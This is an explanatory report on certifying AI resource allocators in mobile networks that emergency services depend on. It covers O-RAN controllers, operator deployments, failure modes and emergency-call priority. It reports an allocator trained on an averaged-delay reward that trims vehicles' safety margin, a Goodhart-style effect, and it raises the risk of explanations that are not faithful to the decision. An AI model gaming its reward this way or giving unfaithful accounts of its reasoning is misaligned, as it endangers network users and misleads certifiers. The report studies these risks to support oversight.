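# Certifying AI Decision-Making in Networks That Emergency Services and Industry Depend On

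## What does AI decide in a communications network?

A mobile network connects phones and machines by radio over a limited band of spectrum. It must continuously divide a fixed capacity among all the users and machines within reach of a mast, such as someone streaming video, a car downloading a map, an ambulance crew and a robot arm in a factory. Resource allocation is the division of this radio capacity, and of the computing power and routes behind it. The software that does it is called the allocator. For decades engineers wrote allocators as fixed rules. Operators now give a growing part of the work to AI systems, which learn their behaviour from data or work through a problem in text before they act.

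A poor decision by an allocator usually stalls a video and hurts nobody, but the same masts also carry emergency calls and, increasingly, the signals that start and stop machines. A network is resilience-critical if its failure or slow recovery endangers people or essential services. People normally want equipment in such a network to be certified before they rely on it. Certification is a formal finding, by the maker or an independent body, that a system meets stated requirements. How a certifier should treat an AI allocator is unsettled. The main dispute is whether a record of good decisions is enough or whether the certifier should also see how the system reached them. The answer depends largely on what the allocator decides and how fast.

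### Blocks, priorities and slices

A 5G base station divides its radio channel by frequency and by time. It usually shares the channel in resource blocks, each a group of twelve adjacent narrow frequencies assigned to one user for one time slot. In a common configuration, a channel 100 MHz wide holds 273 blocks and a slot lasts half a millisecond, so the station has roughly 546,000 blocks to assign every second in each cell (the area that one radio serves).

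The program that gives them out is the scheduler, and a conventional one needs no AI. A standard rule, proportional fairness, gives the next block to the user with the largest value of

$$\frac{r_i}{R_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the data rate user $i$ could get right now and $R_i$ is the average rate that user has had recently. Suppose a phone near the mast could receive 100 megabits per second and has been averaging 50, while a phone at the edge of the cell could receive 10 and has been averaging 2. The ratios are 2 and 5, so the phone at the edge gets the block. The rule favours good radio conditions without starving the users who never have them.

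The 5G standards sort data flows into classes, each with a priority, a tolerated loss rate and a delay budget, which is 100 milliseconds for a voice call and 300 for ordinary web browsing. The scheduler weights its decisions accordingly. Emergency users can have even higher priority, and in some networks they can also pre-empt lower-priority users by taking their capacity.

An operator can also run a slice, a share of one physical network that works as if it were a separate network with its own service guarantees. Telecompaper's *T-Mobile 5G powers MLB All-Stars Week* reports that T-Mobile US provided dedicated slices for security and for baseball staff at a stadium in Philadelphia. In the radio part of the network, the operator can set a slice's dedicated share, which stays empty when the slice is idle; its guaranteed minimum, which others may borrow until the slice needs it; and its ceiling.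 A minimum of 10% on the channel described above reserves 27 blocks per slot. An engineer or program that can change this minimum controls how much capacity the slice's users get when the cell is full.

### Three speeds of control

Network control is a repeating loop of measuring, deciding and acting, and each loop must finish within a fixed time limit. The measurements, called telemetry, include load, signal quality and failed connections. The time limit largely determines which kind of AI can be used.

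| Length of one cycle | Where the software runs | Typical decisions | AI that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a millisecond | Inside the base station | Which user gets which blocks | Small learned policies |
| About 10 milliseconds to 1 second | A nearby controller | Slice shares, moving users between cells | Policies trained by reinforcement learning |
| Seconds to days | The operator's management system | Antenna settings, energy saving, preparing for events | Forecasting models, language-model agents |

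The fastest loop leaves time to run little more than a small neural network. The neural network might replace the fairness formula, or it might only improve one of the formula's inputs by predicting how good a phone's signal will be in the next slot.

In the middle loop, researchers often use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. The product is a policy, a function from the current measurements to an action. A simple reward for a slicing policy would be

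$$\text{reward}_t = \text{data delivered}_t - \lambda \times \text{late packets}_t$$

and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total, usually in a simulator before the policy touches a live network. The designer picks $\lambda$, which says how much delivered data one late packet is worth. If it is too small, the best policy by this measure will sacrifice the packets that had to arrive on time.

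The controller for this middle loop comes from Open RAN, an effort to break up the radio access network (the masts and the equipment that runs them), which a single supplier has traditionally sold as a closed product. The O-RAN Alliance, a group of operators and suppliers founded in 2018, publishes interfaces between the parts and has added a two-part component called the RAN Intelligent Controller. The near-real-time part runs loops of 10 milliseconds to a second and hosts small applications called xApps. The non-real-time part sits in the management system, runs loops longer than a second and hosts applications called rApps. An rApp sends policies and forecasts to the near-real-time controller, for example "keep delay in the ambulance slice under 50 milliseconds". An xApp requests regular reports from the base station, for example every 100 milliseconds. It uses each report to compute new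 slice shares and sends them back as a control message. The scheduler then fills about 200 slots under those shares before the next message arrives. Loops shorter than 10 milliseconds stay inside the base station.

Different companies can supply xApps, which is much of the appeal. It also means that two xApps can change the same setting in opposite directions even if each is sensible on its own, so the design includes a function for resolving conflicts.

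Language models are being introduced in the slowest control loop. An agent here is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that reads telemetry, reasons about it and acts through software tools. *Foundation Models for Wireless Communications* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts large pre-trained models for wireless networks by what they learn from and what they are good for. Models trained on network telemetry or interference maps suit power control, scheduling and slicing. Agents that draw on standards documents, telemetry, tools and digital twins (software replicas of a network) suit troubleshooting and coordinating many network functions. The paper also notes that standard language models struggle to meet strict latency limits. A language model produces its answer one word-fragment at a time, so even at 200 fragments a second, a 100-fragment answer takes half a second. In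 that time, every scheduler in the area fills a thousand slots. Models trained from scratch on radio data are often smaller, which makes them better candidates for the faster loops.

### One decision, from telemetry to action

The German operator Deutsche Telekom has used RAN Guardian, a language-model system built with Google's Gemini models, since November 2025 to help its network handle crowds. The system shows how a slow decision reaches the radio. In the company's announcement, Geelen described it as several agents that pass work to one another. One searches online directories and social media for public events, estimates their size and location, and verifies its own findings. Another uses this list to work out whether the nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, monitors key measurements live, and recommends an action if utilisation runs high. A further agent carries out the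 action, by reallocating resources or changing a configuration, and records it and its outcome.

During the Carnival season of February 2026, RAN Guardian identified about 130 parades and events that were each likely to draw more than 10,000 people. Geelen reports in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience with Agentic AI* that 611 mobile sites served those events. The system checked all the sites beforehand and monitored most of them live. Five reached peak load, and the system adjusted them during the events.

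At one of those five sites, the decision began with a web page about a parade, which led to a crowd estimate, a list of masts, a live load reading and finally a changed setting. The scheduler, not the agent, still chose which phone got which block in every slot, within the bounds of the new setting. This is typical of AI in the slow loop. It makes few decisions, but each one sets the bounds for an enormous number of fast ones, and a mistake stays in force until a later cycle or an engineer corrects it. The chain also starts outside the network, with text that anyone can publish.

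### Who recommends and who acts

Operators describe very different arrangements as "autonomous". *AT&T, T-Mobile Expand AI Network Tasks as Legg Says Full Autonomy Remains* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that AT&T's agents sort through a network incident and prepare a repair option, which an engineer then reviews. T-Mobile's software, by contrast, adjusts antennas itself. AT&T lists human checkpoints, logged actions and access controls among its safeguards. Its technology chief, Jeremy Legg, has told Reuters that AI is still years from running a network alone because complicated failures require a person.

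Some products can either recommend changes or make them. Nokia and Amazon's cloud business announced agents for network slicing in February 2026, with the operators du and Orange, and Amazon lists four modes for them: chatbot, on-demand, scheduled and autonomous. Deutsche Telekom is extending RAN Guardian into a system called MINDR, which follows a service across the whole network, not just the radio part. Deutsche Telekom's *MINDR* factsheet says the agents "recommend or initiate corrective actions where appropriate". The difference between recommending and initiating matters a great deal to a certifier. When a system recommends, a person decides whether its output reaches the network, though how much protection this gives depends on whether that person has the time and information to disagree. When a system acts, any checks must be in the software or in place beforehand.

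The TM Forum, a telecoms industry association, maintains a scale of network autonomy from Level 0 to Level 5, where Level 5 means no human intervention. Fierce Network's *T-Mobile claims Level 4.5 autonomy with new AI-powered Dynamic CX* reports that most operators stood between Levels 2 and 3 in 2026, and that some had reached Level 4 in particular domains. The 4.5 in that headline is T-Mobile's own rating of one product. Its network chief, Ankur Kapoor, did not claim Level 5 because the company's calendar of public events was only about 95% complete. That figure measures how many crowds the system can predict, but it is little evidence of how safely the system acts on them.

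### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

T-Mobile's Dynamic CX searches public event listings and online activity for likely crowds, prepares the network in advance and then adapts it in what the company calls near real time (*T‑Mobile Introduces Dynamic CX, AI-Powered Technology Designed to Help Keep Customers Connected*, 2026). During the 2026 football World Cup it made more than 11,000 automatic adjustments while engineers monitored performance. *T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience* (Tomás, 2026) places these adjustments in 12 cities, but the tournament had only 11 US host markets. T-Mobile's *How T‑Mobile Built a Network Ready for One of the Largest Live* (2026) says the figure covers 12 major fan events outside the stadiums.

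That works out at more than 900 adjustments per event, far too many for a person to approve one by one. The number is still tiny next to the fast loop, where a single cell's scheduler gets through 11,000 slots in five and a half seconds. T-Mobile does not define a "network optimization", so the number shows that the system routinely acts without a person in the loop, but not how large or risky the actions were. Kapoor also told Fierce Network that throughput rose 58% and connected users 21% at a basketball game in New York, compared with "prior comparable scenarios". It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the AI without knowing how the company chose those scenarios.

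Geelen reports that Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian triggered over 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month and had identified 237,000 events for 2026. The company was extending it to the Czech Republic and Croatia, and planned the first production releases of MINDR for later in 2026. In RCR Wireless News's *Deutsche Telekom puts AI focus on customer services, network operations*, Arash Ashouriha, a senior technology executive at the company, described MINDR as "not just observability" but a first big step towards an autonomous network. The network the company demonstrated in Barcelona adapts to calls, browsing, gaming, industrial applications and robots. *How Deutsche Telekom is rewiring telecommunications with AI* (2026), a customer story from its supplier OpenAI, says the operator adjusts network resources in real time "with various partners", but gives no figures.

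Elisa, a Finnish operator, has automated for longer than either. Nokia's undated profile, *The game changer*, traces the work back to 2008 and reports 51,000 automated tasks a day, including powering down base stations overnight, which cut electricity use by up to 14%. More recently, Elisa's operating chief, Sami Komulainen, said that incidents affecting customers had fallen by more than 80% and put preventive actions at 99%, according to Tomás (2026) in *Elisa targets data center growth through fiber connectivity*. Neither figure has a base year, and much of the gain predates language models, since the Nokia profile already reported a 73% drop in incidents. Elisa's newer work with Google Cloud goes further and is meant to let the network "largely run itself", as Elisa put it in February 2026. TelecomTV's *Elisa and Google Cloud expand collaboration to deliver AI-driven autonomous networks*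 describes agents for diagnosis and for prescribing actions that Elisa was still building.

Operators and suppliers reported all of these figures about their own systems, and none of the figures covers the millisecond scheduler. They do show that by late 2026 AI systems were changing live public networks without prior human approval, mostly in the slow loop and mostly to handle crowds and outages.

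### Reliability, robustness and resilience

The operators' figures also measure two different properties, reliability and robustness, which are easily confused. Reliability means working under the conditions the designers expected. T-Mobile reported 99.9% network availability on the day of the World Cup final, which allows about 86 seconds of outage over 24 hours. Robustness means continuing to work under conditions nobody expected. Elisa's mobile traffic jumped by more than 30% in one night when the pandemic arrived in 2020, and the network carried it without incident, according to Nokia.

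Resilience is how far service falls after a failure and how quickly it returns. In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern cut off T-Mobile customers across much of the United States. The company said that its automation made more than 30,000 antenna adjustments and, together with generators, helped restore coverage to 68% of affected customers within an hour and 98% within eight. Its technology chief, John Saw, gave Reuters figures of about 66% and 90%, which would leave about 10% of affected customers without coverage after eight hours, rather than 2%. EconoTimes found no explanation for the difference.

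An allocator can improve one of these while making another worse. Turning off idle radios at night saves power and does no harm on an ordinary night, but it leaves less spare capacity if a crowd gathers at midnight or a neighbouring mast fails. T-Mobile ran into a version of this problem and built a module that checks where traffic is coming from, so that Dynamic CX can override the energy-saving routine. A certifier who looked only at average performance would have had no reason to ask for that module.

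### What a certifier could ask to see

Evidence of decisions concerns what the allocator did or would do, and it comes from tests, operation or proof. An example would be a log of 10,000 simulated stadium overloads in which the allocator never let the ambulance slice fall below its guaranteed minimum.

Evidence of reasoning covers how the allocator reached a decision: its inputs, its picture of the network and the inference it drew. Suppose the record of one of those 10,000 runs includes the allocator's belief, its internal estimate of the network's state, and shows that it believed a neighbouring mast was working normally when the simulation had switched it off. The ambulance slice kept its minimum in that run only because few ambulances were calling. The run appears as a success in the log of decisions, but comparing the belief with the true state reveals an error that could matter on a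 busier night.

Deutsche Telekom states that all of MINDR's decisions rest on "structured, explainable reasoning". A written explanation is harder to check than a belief about a mast, which can be compared with the mast itself. The explanation may be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision, or it may only be a plausible story about it.

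## How does an AI allocator come to make a wrong decision?

An allocator can decide badly even when every measurement it receives is correct. It may misinterpret the measurements, meet conditions its training did not cover, or optimize for a goal its designers specified badly. A sensible decision may also cause harm if another controller is changing the same setting or if the allocator relied on an incorrect message. A single failure can combine several of these causes.

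### An accurate number, wrongly read

*Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of language-model agents could make an overloaded cell fail completely. The scenario depends on the difference between control channels, which carry the short messages that set up connections and assign resource blocks to each phone, and data channels, which carry the content. A cell's load is usually measured by the share of resource blocks in use, which reflects the data channels.

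1. A neighbouring cell fails, and its devices all try to join this one at once. Engineers call this a signalling storm.
2. Setup messages fill the control channels, and the counters for connection attempts shoot up.
3. The scheduler can no longer get its grants through to phones that were already connected. Their sessions stall, and the congested base station drops them.
4. Without grants, the data channels empty. Block use can fall below 2%, which on the 273-block channel described earlier means about five blocks per slot.
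5. An anomaly-detection agent, trained on measurements of data traffic, has no precedent for this pattern and falls back on what low block use normally means. It classifies the cell as idle and recommends switching off a secondary carrier (an extra band of spectrum that the cell uses), citing the accurate 2% figure.
6. An energy-saving agent receives the recommendation, which suits its own objective, and carries it out automatically. The congestion becomes an outage.

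Every message in this chain is valid and the measurement is right, but the agent wrongly inferred from the low number of blocks in use that few people needed the network. The connection counters suggested otherwise, but the agent had learned from data traffic.

Storms of this kind are a familiar hazard. The analyst firm CCS Insight notes that storms in the core network, which authenticates users and routes their traffic, often arise while engineers are restoring service after another fault. At least one operator, Rakuten Mobile in Japan, has taken humans out of the loop for energy saving at scale, according to Fierce Network's *Rakuten Mobile's journey to autonomy traces back to 26‑year‑old academic research* (2026). Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that Deutsche Telekom is keeping human approval for critical changes. Switching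 off a spare carrier in an apparently idle cell does not look critical, so such a rule would stop the storm scenario only if somebody had classed that action as critical anyway.

An agent can also misread data by giving some of it too much weight. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) argues that language-model agents inherit several such habits from humans. Under anchoring, an agent stays too close to the first number proposed. Under confirmation bias, it looks for evidence that fits what it already expects, and under recency bias, it favours the latest logs over a fuller record. For example, an allocator might keep giving capacity to whichever slice has sent the most recent requests.

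The tutorial tests remedies in two simulated negotiations. In the first, agents for different network slices bargained over resources, and replacing their fixed opening position with a randomised one doubled the energy saved, to a peak of 25%, without breaking the latency limits. In the second, agents shared a memory that faded old entries and highlighted past failures. Compared with agents that had no memory, they cut latency to a fifth and saved about 40% more energy, so the gain may come largely from having a memory and only partly from correcting its biases. Stale telemetry can also give an unbiased agent the same wrong picture of the network.

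### Conditions outside the training

The anomaly-detection agent failed because it had not been trained on storm conditions like these. This problem, called distribution shift, also threatens slicing policies trained by reinforcement learning, because they adapt to the traffic in their training data.

*SlicePlanner* (Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili, 2026) simulated one cell with 26 users in three slices, one each for broadband, low-latency services and simple connected devices. Each run lasted 500 control cycles, and between cycles 200 and 250 traffic arrived in every slice at 2.5 times its usual rate. The paper counted how often each method broke a slice's latency guarantee.

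| Method | Broadband slice | Low-latency slice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 38.2% | 41.5% |
| Threshold rule | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Reinforcement-learning policy | 10.5% | 13.4% |
| SlicePlanner | 5.2% | 6.8% |

The reinforcement-learning policy recovered from the surge more slowly than SlicePlanner, which measures the effect of each change and reverses those that do not help. The percentages cover whole runs, so they do not isolate the damage from the surge, and the learned policy was a baseline in a paper that proposes a competitor. Distribution shift is a real weakness of learned allocators, but in this test the learned policy still broke the guarantees only about a third as often as fixed shares did under the same traffic.

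A weak allocator can perform adequately when traffic is light. *Near-Real-Time Resource Slicing for QoS Optimization in 5G O-RAN* (2025) compares several slicing policies on a network serving ten smartphones. With little traffic, even a mediocre policy met the demand for throughput because the network had spare capacity. With intensive traffic, two of the learned policies performed worse, which the paper attributes to poor generalisation when resources are severely constrained. Tests run mostly on ordinary days would therefore provide little evidence of how an allocator performs under heavy traffic, when its decisions matter most.

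xSlice, the best policy in that comparison, was later one of the baselines beaten in another group's paper. Such rankings depend a good deal on who sets up the test.

### A goal that leaves something out

A reinforcement-learning allocator is trained only to maximize its reward, so a mistake in the reward can lead to wrong decisions. The obvious mistake is to set the weight $\lambda$ for late packets too low, but a designer who puts safety first can still make subtler ones.

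Garcia-Fernandez, Vera-Soto and colleagues (2026), in *DRL-driven RAN Slicing Management*, built an allocator for two slices carrying messages between vehicles and two carrying broadband, and ran it on a real 5G network with emulated users. Leaving out the weights on its terms, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}-\displaystyle\sum_{\text{vehicle slices}}\frac{\text{delay}}{20\text{ ms}} & \text{if any vehicle slice exceeds 20 ms}\\[2ex] -\,\text{unused reserved capacity}+\dfrac{\text{broadband delivered}}{\text{broadband offered}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

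Broadband performance doesn't count if either vehicle slice is late. That priority looks right, but the network reported its counters only every five minutes, so "delay" is a five-minute average. A vehicle in a platoon (a group driving close together) sends a message every 10 milliseconds, or 30,000 in five minutes. Suppose 27,000 of them wait 10 milliseconds and 3,000 wait 100. The average is 19 milliseconds, which is under the 20-millisecond limit, so the allocator incurs no penalty even though one message in ten took five times the limit. The measured delay also covers only the wait in the base station's buffer, which is one part of a message's journey.

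Once the average delay is under 20 milliseconds, the second line of the formula penalises reserved capacity that goes unused, including the vehicles' reserve. Training therefore pushes the allocator to trim the safety margin until the vehicles only just meet their target, and the results fit this. Over a six-hour test, nine in ten of the five-minute averages were below 17.44 milliseconds for one vehicle slice and below 19.79 for the other. An equal four-way split gave the vehicles much shorter delays but used the spectrum badly. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues wanted this trade-off, and by their own specification the allocator worked. However, good performance on the reward cannot show whether the specification describes what a platoon needs. The test also used only the two traffic loads on which the allocator had trained, so it doesn't show how the allocator would perform under any other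 load.

*Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) simulates an attacker that jams the radio channel. A score that combines throughput with long-term reliability shows damage that throughput alone would not. The tutorial on cognitive biases connects such cases with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

### Controllers that work against each other

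Allocators that each pursue a sensible goal well can still fail when they run together. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the three types of conflict between applications that the O-RAN Alliance distinguishes. In a direct conflict, two applications change the same setting. In an indirect conflict, they change different settings with a visible dependency between them, as when one application turns off a radio whose transmit power another is adjusting. In an implicit conflict, which is harder to detect, one application's changes have a side effect on something that another application controls.

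Brach del Prever and colleagues studied a direct conflict on Colosseum, a large radio emulator that reproduced the centre of Rome. One application saved energy by taking blocks away from slices, and the other raised throughput by adding them, each in steps of three. The outcome depends heavily on timing. If both act once a second, the setting can swing back and forth. If one acts every 0.1 seconds and the other every 5, the faster one prevails, because the network simply obeys the latest command. The paper estimates each application's influence from the interval $\tau_i$ between its commands:

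$$w_i=\frac{1/\tau_i}{\sum_j 1/\tau_j}$$

With intervals of 0.1 and 5 seconds, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02. The faster application has more influence because it sends commands more often, not because anyone decided it matters more. Even equal intervals do not guarantee equal influence. If one application always sends its command just after the other, it overwrites the earlier command almost at once, so the earlier application has almost no effect. An operator who tested each application separately would not see either problem.

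*QACM* (2024) cites research in which throughput fell by about 50% when an energy-saving application and a throughput application ran together in one slice. *PACIFISTA* (2024) demonstrates the same conflict on a physical Open RAN testbed. It proposes profiling every application in a sandbox before deployment, then using the profiles to estimate how severely any two would conflict.

Intervening immediately can be unnecessary when two applications conflict. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) simulates a coverage application and an energy-saving application that make opposing requests for transmit power. Its method considers how long a drop in signal strength is likely to last and whether the network will recover unaided. It avoided 30% of unnecessary interventions while keeping a statistical guarantee on signal strength.

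Conflict also arises when each slice has its own allocator and they all share one pool of blocks. *CoSlice* (Wang, Choi and Chen, 2026) describes such a system, in which each allocator sees only its own slice. If the requests add up to more than the pool holds, the system cuts them all by the same proportion. In one of the paper's traffic reports, which covers 100 control steps, the low-latency slice had severe violations about half the time and the slice for simple devices had none, yet both received about 7% less than they had requested.

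Wang and colleagues added a language model that periodically reviews the whole network and sets how much weight each agent puts on service guarantees versus saving blocks. Violations were lower than when the same agents worked independently. The complete system reduced the average violation by 19.4% with three slices and 37.9% with six, compared with the best rival method. The worst moments matter more than the average in a network that emergency services depend on, but the 99th percentile, which describes those moments, improved by only 0.2% in the three-slice test.

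One might hope that agents with different goals could sort out their conflicts by talking. Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues apply a result from economics, due to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, that limits how far this can work. An agent that wants more capacity than its peer would choose to give has a reason to exaggerate its need. The peer expects the exaggeration and discounts fine detail, so only coarse categories remain believable. If $\Delta$ measures how far apart the two agents' preferred actions are, the greatest number of categories is

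$$N(\Delta)=\left\lceil -\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1+\tfrac{2}{\Delta}}\,\right\rceil$$

At $\Delta=0.05$ the sender can credibly distinguish three levels of need, and at 0.1 only two. From 0.25 upwards there is only one level, so the message carries no information. The theorem assumes rational senders who exaggerate on purpose, and adapting it to language models remains an open problem.

### Mistakes that pass from one agent to the next

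In the storm scenario, neither the energy-saving agent nor the agent that advised it had an incentive to exaggerate. The advice was an unintentional error. To prevent the outage, the energy-saving agent would have had to detect that its adviser was unreliable that evening.

Chergui and colleagues simulated that problem with five agents in one cell, each running a telecoms language model with 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. When the storm began, the traffic balancer, energy saver, slice guardian and anomaly detector misread the cell as idle because their training had included no storms. The fifth agent, a mobility manager, received the counters for connection attempts and had trained on storms, and it classified the situation correctly. The balancer then had to choose an action after receiving the other four agents' assessments, three of which matched its own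 incorrect one.

A common safeguard rejects messages that differ too much from the rest. Here it would have made things worse, because the correct agent differed most from the group. Ranking the agents by how little they differed put every mistaken agent above the correct one.

The alternative that the paper proposes is to compare each message with what its sender ought to have concluded. The balancer knows which counters each colleague receives. It evaluates those counters itself, starting from a neutral assumption, and obtains an expected belief for that colleague. The trust weight is then

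$$w = 1-e^{-\eta\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\text{confidence the sender asserts}}{\text{distance from the expected belief}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The distance takes account of cost: mistaking a storm for an idle cell counts as 1.00, and mistaking an idle cell for a storm as only 0.15. A confident report earns trust if the sender's own data support it, however unpopular it is.

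The balancer gave a weight of 0.451 to the mobility manager, which was correct, and 0.036 to the anomaly detector. Chergui and colleagues describe this as a thirteenfold advantage over the mistaken majority, but that ratio applies only to the anomaly detector. The energy saver received 0.172 and the slice guardian 0.159, so the mobility manager had less than three times the weight of either. The balancer gave its own belief a weight of 0.17.

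They also varied how deeply the balancer modelled its colleagues.

| Depth | What the balancer takes into account | Share of correct decisions | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its own belief only | 0 | 0.32 ms |
| 1 | Colleagues' reports, taken as they come | 0.05 | 0.40 ms |
| 2 | What each colleague should have concluded | 1.0 | 1.52 ms |
| 3 | Also what colleagues believe about the balancer's beliefs | 0.083 | 2.57 ms |

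Depth 2 works because the balancer can check its expectations against telemetry. No counter measures what a colleague believes about the balancer, so depth 3 adds guesswork and accuracy falls sharply. It also matters for certification that the balancer's stated confidence was unreliable even at depth 2, where every decision was right. The calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual correctness, was 0.676 on a scale where 0 is perfect.

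The experiment covered only one simulated cell and one kind of storm, and the researchers arranged for exactly one agent to have the relevant training. They scored the balancer's choice but did not simulate the carrier switch-off or the outage. The study shows that a correct minority can lose to a mistaken majority and that checking beliefs against data can reverse this, but not how often either would happen in a working network.

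Corrections also have to arrive in time. In a separate calculation that used a statistical stand-in for the language models, agents connected in a branching tree took 149 milliseconds to reach a consistent view, longer than the 100 milliseconds the control loop allowed. Agents connected in a ring took 70 milliseconds, and agents that were all directly linked to each other took 3 milliseconds.

Agents may pass on unfinished reasoning as well as conclusions. Gajjar, Ojo and Shah (2026), in *TeleResilienceBench*, tested whether a model can recover from faulty reasoning that it is given. They gave telecoms questions to a weak model, kept 818 that it answered incorrectly, and cut off each piece of reasoning at about the halfway point. A second model then continued the reasoning and chose an answer. The best of eight models, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, reached the correct answer in 29.1%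 of cases, averaged over seven subject areas. It gave the weak model's wrong answer in 25.7% of cases and a different wrong answer in 44.4%. On diagnosing network faults from logs, the subject closest to an allocator's work, the best recovery rate was 19.8%.

Larger models scored higher only in some cases. Three Qwen 3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters all scored about 17%, while a Nemotron model with 4 billion reached 27.5%. Gajjar and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized open models, and much larger ones may recover far more often. They also published no scores for the same eight models answering the same questions without the inherited reasoning, so it is hard to say how much of the failure came from that reasoning and how much from the difficulty of the questions.

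A mistake can spread through the steps of a single agent's work, too. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) set 3,392 problems in *WirelessBench*, many of which require a chain of results: estimate a user's position, look up the signal quality there, choose a slice, then calculate the bandwidth. They sorted the errors of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, into four kinds. Wrong formulas accounted for 31%, broken chains for 28% and arithmetic slips for 18%. In a broken chain, the model might calculate a bandwidth correctly and then use it as a data rate.

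The remaining 23% were confusions of unit or magnitude, the most dangerous kind of error in a network. Mixing up dBW and dBm, two common units of radio power, changes the power by a factor of 1,000. Agents with software tools such as a calculator and a unit converter made almost none of these mistakes. The study covered only GPT-4o and Qwen-Turbo, both now old, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. However, giving an allocator these tools takes little effort, and a certifier can easily check whether it has them.

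### Has an AI controller caused an outage?

As of early December 2026, no public account appears to trace an outage of a live mobile network to an AI controller. All the failures described above come from simulations, testbeds, benchmarks or worked scenarios. *Eight outages in six days* (Nandlall, 2026) investigates a cluster of unexplained outages at Microsoft, Apple, the US aviation regulator and elsewhere, and considers a coordinated attack and the accelerating pace of software changes as possible causes. These outages were not failures of AI allocators in mobile networks.

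The clean record is some reassurance, especially alongside the fall in incidents that Elisa attributes to its automation. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI systems have only recently begun changing live networks without approval, and an outage they caused might be hard to recognise. After the storm scenario, the log would contain an accurate measurement, a valid recommendation and a properly authorised command to switch off a carrier. An engineer could reasonably attribute the outage to overload. To identify the cause, the engineer would also need a record that the anomaly-detection agent had classified the cell as idle.

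## What happens to emergency calls when capacity is misallocated?

An emergency call can get through despite many allocation errors that would block an ordinary call, because mobile standards let it take capacity from other users and, if necessary, use a competitor's network. These protections work well when a cell is short of capacity, but badly when a mast is still transmitting and the network behind it cannot carry the call. Conventional faults have caused several failures of this second kind, and official inquiries have recorded what happened to the callers.

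### From the handset to the call centre

About 78% of emergency calls in Australia come from mobile phones, according to Optus' *Submission to Triple Zero Custodian* (2026). Optus, the country's second-largest operator, says every party that handles such a call is a potential point of failure. An allocator can help or harm the call at five stages.

1. The phone finds a cell. It normally attaches to one of its own operator's cells. If it finds none, it may use any other operator's cell for emergency calls only, which engineers call camping on. An allocator can help by adjusting antennas to cover for a failed mast, as T-Mobile's did after Winter Storm Fern. It can do harm by switching off the only cell within reach.
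2. The cell controls who may try to connect. An overloaded cell can broadcast an instruction that makes phones hold back some of their attempts. The 5G standards put emergency calls in a category of their own, so an operator can restrict other traffic and leave them free. An allocator that imposes these limits early keeps the connection channel clear. If it acts late, as it might in a signalling storm, the exemption helps less. The first short burst from an ordinary phone does not identify the call as an emergency, so it can collide with anyone else's.
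3. The base station finds resource blocks for the call. Voice needs only a few tens of kilobits per second, so even a badly reduced share often has room for it. Callers at the edge of a cell are more exposed, because a weak signal needs more blocks to carry the same speech.
4. The core network registers the caller and sets up the voice connection through a gateway. An allocator that controls routes can steer calls away from a failing gateway, or into one that an engineer has closed.
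5. The network passes the call to an emergency centre, with the caller's number and location. In the United States the location determines which local 911 centre answers. In Australia, Telstra answers all calls to the emergency number, Triple Zero, and transfers them to the police, fire or ambulance service. An overloaded network can deliver the voice without the location, which matters greatly if the caller cannot speak.

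The Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) lists the reasons Australian emergency calls fail: outages, congestion, lack of coverage, and the configuration of networks and phones. Giving emergency calls priority addresses only congestion directly.

### Priority and pre-emption

When a cell is full, the base station decides which connections to admit using a setting called allocation and retention priority, defined by the mobile standards body 3GPP. The setting gives each connection a level from 1 (most important) to 15 and specifies whether it can take capacity from others and whether it can lose capacity to them. An operator might give emergency calls level 1 and let them take capacity but not lose it, and give video level 12 with the opposite permissions. If an emergency call then reaches a full cell, the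 base station can drop a video stream and give its capacity to the caller.

This setting determines which calls the network admits and which it keeps. Once the call is connected, the scheduler orders its packets by the class priorities described earlier. Operators choose the values, so a configuration mistake or an AI allocator with permission to change them can remove the protection. Whether an emergency call can take blocks from another slice's dedicated share depends on the equipment and how the operator has set it up.

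A formula from telephone engineering shows how much pre-emption matters. Engineers measure demand in erlangs, the average number of calls that would be in progress if the network blocked none. For example, 200 calls an hour lasting three minutes each amount to 10 erlangs. If calls arrive at random, the Erlang B formula gives the share that finds all $N$ channels busy at a demand of $A$ erlangs:

$$B(A,N)=\frac{A^N/N!}{\sum_{k=0}^{N}A^k/k!}$$

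A channel here means capacity for one call. Suppose an allocator cuts a cell from 20 channels to 12 on a quiet evening, and a nearby accident then doubles the number of calls.

| Demand | Channels | Share blocked | Calls blocked per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 erlangs | 20 | 0.2% | Less than 1 of 200 |
| 10 erlangs | 12 | 12% | 24 of 200 |
| 20 erlangs | 20 | 16% | 64 of 400 |
| 20 erlangs | 12 | 45% | 181 of 400 |

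The cut adds about 12 percentage points to blocking on the quiet evening but about 29 after the accident.

The calculation assumes that no call can pre-empt another and that blocked callers do not redial. Suppose one call in twenty after the accident is an emergency call, which makes 1 erlang of emergency traffic. If those calls can pre-empt all the others, they compete only with each other for the 12 channels, and the chance that one is blocked falls below one in a billion. Redialling increases the share of attempts that fail, from 12% to about 25% on the quiet evening if every blocked caller keeps trying at random intervals. After the accident, 12 channels cannot carry 20 erlangs, so the backlog grows until people give up.

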